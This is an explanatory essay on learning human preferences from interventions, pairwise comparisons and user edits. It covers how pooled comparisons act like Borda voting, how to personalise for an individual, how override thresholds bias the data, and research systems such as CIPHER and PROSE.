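Not every interruption is an objection. Anthropic had its model sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. The largest group, 32 per cent, supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, in 7 per cent the user already had enough help to continue alone, and in another 7 per cent the user wanted to take the next step personally. Only 5 per cent changed the requirements. A learner that treated all of these as criticism of the agent's last action would often be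 wrong. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers most often said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task (65 per cent), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 per cent) or had changed more than they asked (51 per cent). Only 34 per cent mentioned risky or destructive commands. Corrective interventions therefore seem to provide more information about what users want than about what is dangerous.

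Under the centaur model's override rule, someone who has learned to redirect an agent with a few words will step in over smaller disagreements than a beginner would, because intervening takes her less effort. Her interruption may be a more reliable guide to what the agent should do differently, but weaker evidence that the mistake was serious.

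## One person's preferences or the crowd's

Cursor trains one Composer model for all its users, and a new household robot has only other people's behaviour to learn from at first. Both end up serving some typical person. Who that person is depends on which people the developers learn from and how they combine what they learn.

### What "average human" can mean

This example is the author's own, with invented numbers. A company has sold thermostats to 100 people, of whom 60 want 20 degrees and 40 want 25. The mean preference is 22 degrees, which nobody wants, and the majority preference is 20. Suppose every thermostat starts at 20 and the company trains its next model only on overrides. The 60 who want 20 never override the setting, so the company gets data only from the 40 who want 25, and the new model sets every home to 25.

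The best temperature for the group depends on how much people mind a mismatch. If the daily loss is the square of the gap, as in the earlier thermostat example, then 22 degrees is best, with an average loss of 6 per person, compared with 10 at 20 degrees and 15 at 25. If the loss is the size of the gap, 20 degrees is best, with an average loss of 2, compared with 2.4 at 22 degrees.

Those figures assume that people have to live with the setting. Suppose instead that they can override it, that overriding counts as a loss of 4, and that the loss from a wrong temperature is the squared gap. A default of 20 then gives an average loss of 1.6 per person, because the 40 turn the dial and the 60 lose nothing. A default of 22 gives an average loss of 4, because the 40 still turn the dial and the 60 put up with a temperature they don't want. The majority's temperature remains the better default until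 the loss from overriding reaches 15. A company that underestimates the trouble of overriding may therefore choose a default that suits the majority and leaves everyone else worse off than it expects.

### Pooled comparisons work like a vote

Language model developers usually ask people which of two answers is better, then fit one reward to the pooled replies. Methods that turn corrections into comparisons, such as the one the Qwen team used on engineers' objections, do much the same when many people supply the corrections.

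*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a reward fitted this way ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the share of comparisons it wins against the others. The table applies this rule to the thermostat owners, assuming that each owner always picks the temperature nearer to her own preference and that every pair comes up equally often.

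| Temperature | Comparisons won among 20, 22 and 25 | Comparisons won among 20, 22, 25 and 29 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 60% |
| 22 | 50% | 67% |
| 25 | 40% | 60% |
| 29 | | 13% |

With three options, the company concludes that people want 20 degrees. If it also asks about 29, it concludes that they want 22. Nobody wants 29, but including it favors 22 over 20, because everyone prefers 22 to 29, while the 40 prefer 29 to 20. The result depends on which alternatives the company happened to ask about, and collecting more answers of the same kind doesn't change that.

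People can also exploit the rule. If the 60 pretended to like 29 better than anything except 20, then 20 would come first again. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who know how the system works have a reason to misreport their preferences.

They also describe a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for university. If the information has a value of −1 for 80 per cent of users and 20 for the rest, its average value is 3.2. But comparisons record only which option a user prefers, not how strongly, and 80 per cent of them favour omitting the information, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

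The rule can also favour an option that nobody likes much. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) imagine three equally common types of reader. The first gives a long summary a reward of 4, a medium one 1 and a short one 0. The second swaps the rewards for long and short, and the third gives the medium summary 1 and the others 0. The average reward is 1.33 for the long and short summaries and 1 for the medium one. But if people choose by the Boltzmann model, the medium summary wins about 50.3 per cent of its comparisons, so pooled training prefers it. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) says such training targets a "mythical" representative user. It measures the damage by dividing the best possible average utility by the average utility the trained model achieves. For a model that always writes medium summaries, this ratio is 1.33.

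To find out how often this matters, Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center opinion surveys. They estimated how strongly different groups favoured each answer, then worked out how pooled comparisons would rank the answers. In 20 per cent of the questions, they could change the ranking by changing only how often each answer appeared in the comparisons, and in 9 per cent they could change which answer came first. The opinions are real, but Pew never asked people to compare answers, so the figures depend on the model used to convert survey answers into rewards.

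Pooling can be harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the ranking matches the average reward if people's disagreements follow the same well-behaved distribution for every option. This assumption is plausible when the disagreements come from how carefully people read two answers, but not when they are about Pell Grants. If people could score each option on a common scale instead of comparing two, ordinary regression would recover the average.

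### Why a single policy should follow the average reward

Shirali and colleagues argue that if one policy has to serve everyone, it should maximise the average of people's rewards. They start from the fact that a person's comparisons show how much better one option is for her than another, but not how well off she is overall. Adding 10 to all her rewards wouldn't change any of her choices. A sensible way of combining people's rewards should therefore give the same ranking before and after such a change.

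Many attractive rules fail this test. Suppose a designer picks the option that is best for the worst-off person. Option X is worth 4 to Ann and 1 to Ben, and option Y is worth 2 to each of them, so the rule picks Y. Adding 10 to both of Ben's rewards would not change any of his choices, but X is then worth 4 and 11 and Y is worth 2 and 12, so the rule picks X. X has the higher average in both cases. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums pass the test. Using unequal weights would require a reason to count some people more than others.

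This is a good argument about what comparisons can support, but it doesn't show that the average is fair. Shirali and colleagues say that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight, and the choice is social as well as technical. They also warn against treating the resulting policy as a statement of what the population values.

Another difficulty is the unit of measurement. In the Boltzmann model, someone who picks the same option every time appears to have a larger difference in reward than someone who wavers. The average therefore gives more weight to people who answer consistently, whether they care more or are just more careful.

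### What a little information about raters restores

Pooled comparisons miss the average reward because the link between reward and choice is curved. Under the Boltzmann model, someone to whom option A is worth Δ more than option B chooses A with probability

S(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

Once Δ is large, increasing it further hardly changes a person's choices. A few people with very strong preferences can therefore reverse the sign of the average Δ while barely changing the share of answers that favour A.

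In an invented example, everyone in one town chooses A over B 55 per cent of the time, so A's reward is 0.20 higher than B's for each of them. In a second town, three-quarters of the people choose A 73 per cent of the time and the rest choose it 1 per cent of the time. A's reward is then 0.99 higher than B's for the first group and 4.60 lower for the second, which averages to 0.40 lower across the town. If each person answers once and anonymously, 55 per cent of the answers favour A in both towns, but the average reward is higher for A in the first town and for B in the second. Shirali and colleagues prove that without information about who gave which answer, no method can always recover the ranking by average reward.

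Two answers from the same person already help. In the first town, about 30 per cent of people would choose A both times, and in the second town about 40 per cent. The company still doesn't need anyone's name, only a record that the two answers came from one person. Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to estimate how much Δ varies between people, and then correct the formula that links rewards to pooled choices:

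share choosing A ≈ S(m) + ½ S″(m) × variance of Δ

Here m is the average of Δ, and S″ measures how sharply S bends at m. For the second town, the uncorrected formula S(m) predicts that 40 per cent of answers favour A. The corrected formula predicts 54 per cent, close to the true 55. In a simulation with three types of user, standard training favoured compromise options, while the corrected version favoured the options with the highest average reward.

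If a company has an answer from every type of user on every comparison, it can find the average reward exactly by keeping only the comparisons on which all the types agree. If one type prefers A by odds of 3 to 1 and another prefers B by 9 to 1, the odds of both choosing A rather than both choosing B are 3 × 1/9, or 1 to 3. Multiplying the odds adds up the differences in reward, so unanimous answers more often favour the option with the higher total. In tests on a language model with three simulated types of user, this method raised agreement with the average reward from 67.4 to 71.7 per cent. But it discards every disagreement, and Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, so must any method that trains the policy directly on such data and reliably finds the best policy. A company can use the disagreements by learning a separate reward for each type and averaging them,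 but this takes more training and storage.

*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) works out how many answers each person has to give. The number grows only with the logarithm of 1/gap, where the gap is the smallest difference in average utility that the ranking has to detect. With a method that randomly varies how many answers it uses from each person, the expected number stays constant as the gap shrinks. The number needed can still exceed what people normally provide. With one of the paper's estimators, the result for the second town would favour B only if each person gave at least about 12 answers, whereas an early data set from LM Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, had fewer than three votes per user. The theory also treats repeated answers as independent, but someone who sees the same pair 12 times will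 probably remember her earlier answers.

Response times may help solve this problem. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use a standard model from psychology in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold. People with stronger preferences reach the threshold sooner, so a fast answer indicates a strong preference. They prove that choices and response times together reveal the average preference, even if every person is anonymous and answers only once. The proof assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding, so a naturally hasty person would appear to have strong preferences. The method would be harder to apply to interventions, because a dishwasher's owner may react slowly only because she was looking at her phone.

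### How many corrections it takes to know one person

All these methods are designed to produce a better average, so the thermostat owner who wants 25 degrees would still get 22. To do better for her, the machine has to give her corrections more weight than other people's.

Castro and colleagues' formula for a single message extends easily to n corrections, if each one counts as another noisy message. The best estimate is then

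w × (average of her corrections) + (1 − w) × (population mean)

w = n / (n + r), where r = noise variance / population variance

The table uses r = 4, which means one person's corrections vary twice as widely as true preferences do across the population. The population mean is 22, and her corrections average 25.

| Corrections | Weight on her own data | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 22.0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 22.6 |
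| 4 | 0.5 | 23.5 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 24.4 |
| 36 | 0.9 | 24.7 |

If she makes one correction a week, her corrections count as much as the crowd's preferences after a month and four times as much after four months. If r were 0.25, because her corrections were precise or people differed widely, a single correction would have a weight of 0.8. When people hardly differ, r is large, and the machine should stay close to the crowd's preferences. The value function that carried over to strangers in Wang and Fitzgerald's experiment is useful for the same reason.

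To estimate r, the machine's makers need to know how much corrections vary within one person and between people. Pooled data give only the total variation. A company that doesn't record which corrections came from the same customer therefore can't tell how far to trust that customer's corrections, even if it later decides to personalise its product.

The formula also adjusts slowly to her corrections because it treats the population as one bell curve. If the machine instead assumes that people fall into two groups, at 20 and 25 degrees, it only has to work out which group she belongs to. With the same variances, four corrections averaging 25 give an 84 per cent probability that she is in the warmer group, and the estimate becomes 24.2 instead of 23.5. This assumption would work badly for someone who wants 23 degrees, because she fits neither group.

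### How the override threshold distorts the count

The formula assumes that corrections are a fair sample of what the person wants, but she corrects the machine only when the gap between its setting and her preference exceeds her override threshold. If an owner prefers 21.9 degrees but never touches the dial, n stays at zero and the formula gives her own preference no weight.

The threshold also distorts the corrections she does make. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the temperature she wants varies from day to day around an average of 21, with a standard deviation of 2, and the thermostat returns to 20 every morning.

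| Override threshold | Days with an override | Average of her overrides | Average if each silent day counts as a vote for 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 100% | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 2 degrees | 38% | 22.2 | 20.8 |
| 4 degrees | 7% | 24.1 | 20.3 |

A machine that learns only from overrides overestimates how warm she wants her home, because she corrects it mainly when she feels unusually cold. As the overrides accumulate, w approaches 1 and the machine becomes more confident in the wrong temperature. The same thing happened to the company that heard only from the 40 customers. A machine that treats silence as approval makes the opposite error and stays too close to the default.

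Both errors grow with the threshold, so they are largest for people who find the dial hard to reach. To correct for them, the machine has to interpret silent days the way the centaur machine does, which requires an estimate of the person's intervention cost.

### Learning a writer's taste from edits

Writing assistants seem well suited to learning about individuals, because an edit shows exactly what the person changed. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early system of this kind, CIPHER. After each edit, a language model writes a short description of the preference that would explain it, such as "bullet points, brief". For the next document, the system looks up the descriptions from the most similar earlier documents, merges them and adds the result to its instructions. The inferred preferences are kept as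 text, without changing the underlying model, so the user can read and correct them.

CIPHER reduced the amount of editing by 31 per cent for summaries and 73 per cent for emails across 200 documents. A system that inferred one general preference from all the edits to summaries did worse than one that learned nothing, because the simulated user wanted news articles summarised in a playful style and encyclopedia entries in bullet points. One person's preferences can therefore vary by situation, and averaging them causes problems similar to those of averaging preferences across a crowd.

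GPT-4 simulated the user in these tests. In a small check with three people, 60 per cent of CIPHER's summaries needed no edits, compared with 77 per cent for a system that was given the correct preference. But Gao and colleagues told these people which preference to apply, so the check doesn't show whether CIPHER can learn a person's own preference.

If the user changes little or nothing in a draft, CIPHER records its current guess about her preferences as correct. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, object that a user can leave a draft unedited whether it meets 65 per cent of her preferences or all of them, and that the first draft influences her final text. Their system, PROSE, learns from texts that the user wrote alone. For each one, it writes its own version from its current guess about her style, compares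 the two, revises the guess and tries again. It then drops any part of the guess that her other texts don't support. PROSE scored 33 per cent better than CIPHER, again with simulated users. It doesn't rely on unedited drafts, but the user has to do some of the writing that she wanted the assistant to do.

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, studied what happens when users fix only some of what they dislike. They trained models on edits from two kinds of simulated user, one who corrected every fault and one who corrected a random selection. They then measured how much a thorough user would still have to edit, relative to the length of the draft. These are the results for summaries:

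| Training method | Trained on thorough edits | Trained on partial edits |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Copy the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Prefer the edited text to the draft | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Both | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Copying partial edits was almost useless, because the model also copied the faults the user had left in. Learning from a comparison assumes only that the edited text is better than the draft. Comparisons alone worked poorly for summaries, where the trained models tended to repeat themselves, but better than copying for emails. Combining the two methods worked best for summaries by a wide margin.

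The partial editor resembles a person with an override threshold, except that she chooses which faults to fix at random. A real user would presumably fix the worst faults and leave the same minor ones every time, so no amount of data would reveal that she dislikes the minor ones. The amount of data is also a problem. Misra and colleagues trained on 10,000 emails and 20,000 summaries, and someone who edits one email a day would need 27 years to edit 10,000. Their approach can use edits from one person or from many, but in practice a company would have to pool edits from many users, and the model would again learn a typical user's preferences.

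### What happens when real people do the editing

Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, tested simplified versions of these systems on simulated users and real people. Both groups had to make summaries suitable for a given audience, such as children watching television. With simulated users, the systems that learned from edits improved after a single example. With real people, a system that used earlier edits as examples showed no significant improvement over ten summaries. Another system, which kept a written list of preferences, improved, but its eight users had mostly cut sentences, and Gröner and Chiou don't trust the result.

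The simulated users rewrote tirelessly and in a consistent style, which made their preferences easy to infer. Their edited summaries for children were almost twice as long as those of real people, who tended to change only enough to make a text acceptable. As Gröner and Chiou note, this minimal editing made an unchanged summary ambiguous.

Only 30 people remained in the analysis. The study used GPT-4o, and a current model might infer more from the same edits. The instructions told people not to spend too long on each summary, which probably encouraged light editing. But the researchers excluded 16 people who had left the first summary unchanged, assuming they weren't taking the task seriously. A real writing assistant can't exclude such users, whose preferences would be the hardest to learn. The gains that Gao, Aroca-Ouellette, Misra and their colleagues report may therefore be much smaller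 with ordinary users.

### Choices compared with instructions

If edits reveal so little, people could instead describe to the machine what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* compared descriptions with choices. 267 people each made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received only a person's choices, and another received only that person's instructions. Both then predicted the person's choices in 13 new pairs.

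| What the AI knew about the person | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Her 13 choices | 74% |

Choices worked better than instructions for 46 per cent of people and equally well for 27 per cent, who together make up the three-quarters mentioned earlier. Instructions worked better for 28 per cent. The average advantage of choices was small, but two well-chosen ones were enough to match the instructions.

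The problem seems to lie in how people describe their preferences. When Claude wrote a description based on someone's choices, a second copy of Claude that read only this description predicted 73 per cent of that person's new decisions. Choices had the largest advantage among people who departed most often from the standard economic theory of choice, perhaps because their preferences are harder to put into words. People also couldn't tell which method suited them. When one method was better, they picked it 56 per cent of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing.

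The first row of the table shows the machine's accuracy when it knows nothing about the individual. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so general knowledge added 15 points and the person's own choices added another 9. Lotteries may understate how much there is to learn about a person, since many of the pairs had an option that most people would consider better. General knowledge should help less in a domain where tastes differ more.

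Interventions are less informative choices than these. The researchers picked the 13 pairs and deliberately included some close ones. Two choices between options of clearly different value raised the AI's accuracy only to 68 per cent, less than written instructions did, because nearly everyone chooses the same way in such cases. A person who intervenes only when a mistake is worth the trouble provides mostly easy choices like these. When the dishwasher's owner stops the robot from putting a wine glass beside a cast-iron pan, the robot learns something that almost any other owner would have taught it. Her views on where the mugs go would distinguish her from other people, but she doesn't intervene when the robot misplaces a mug.
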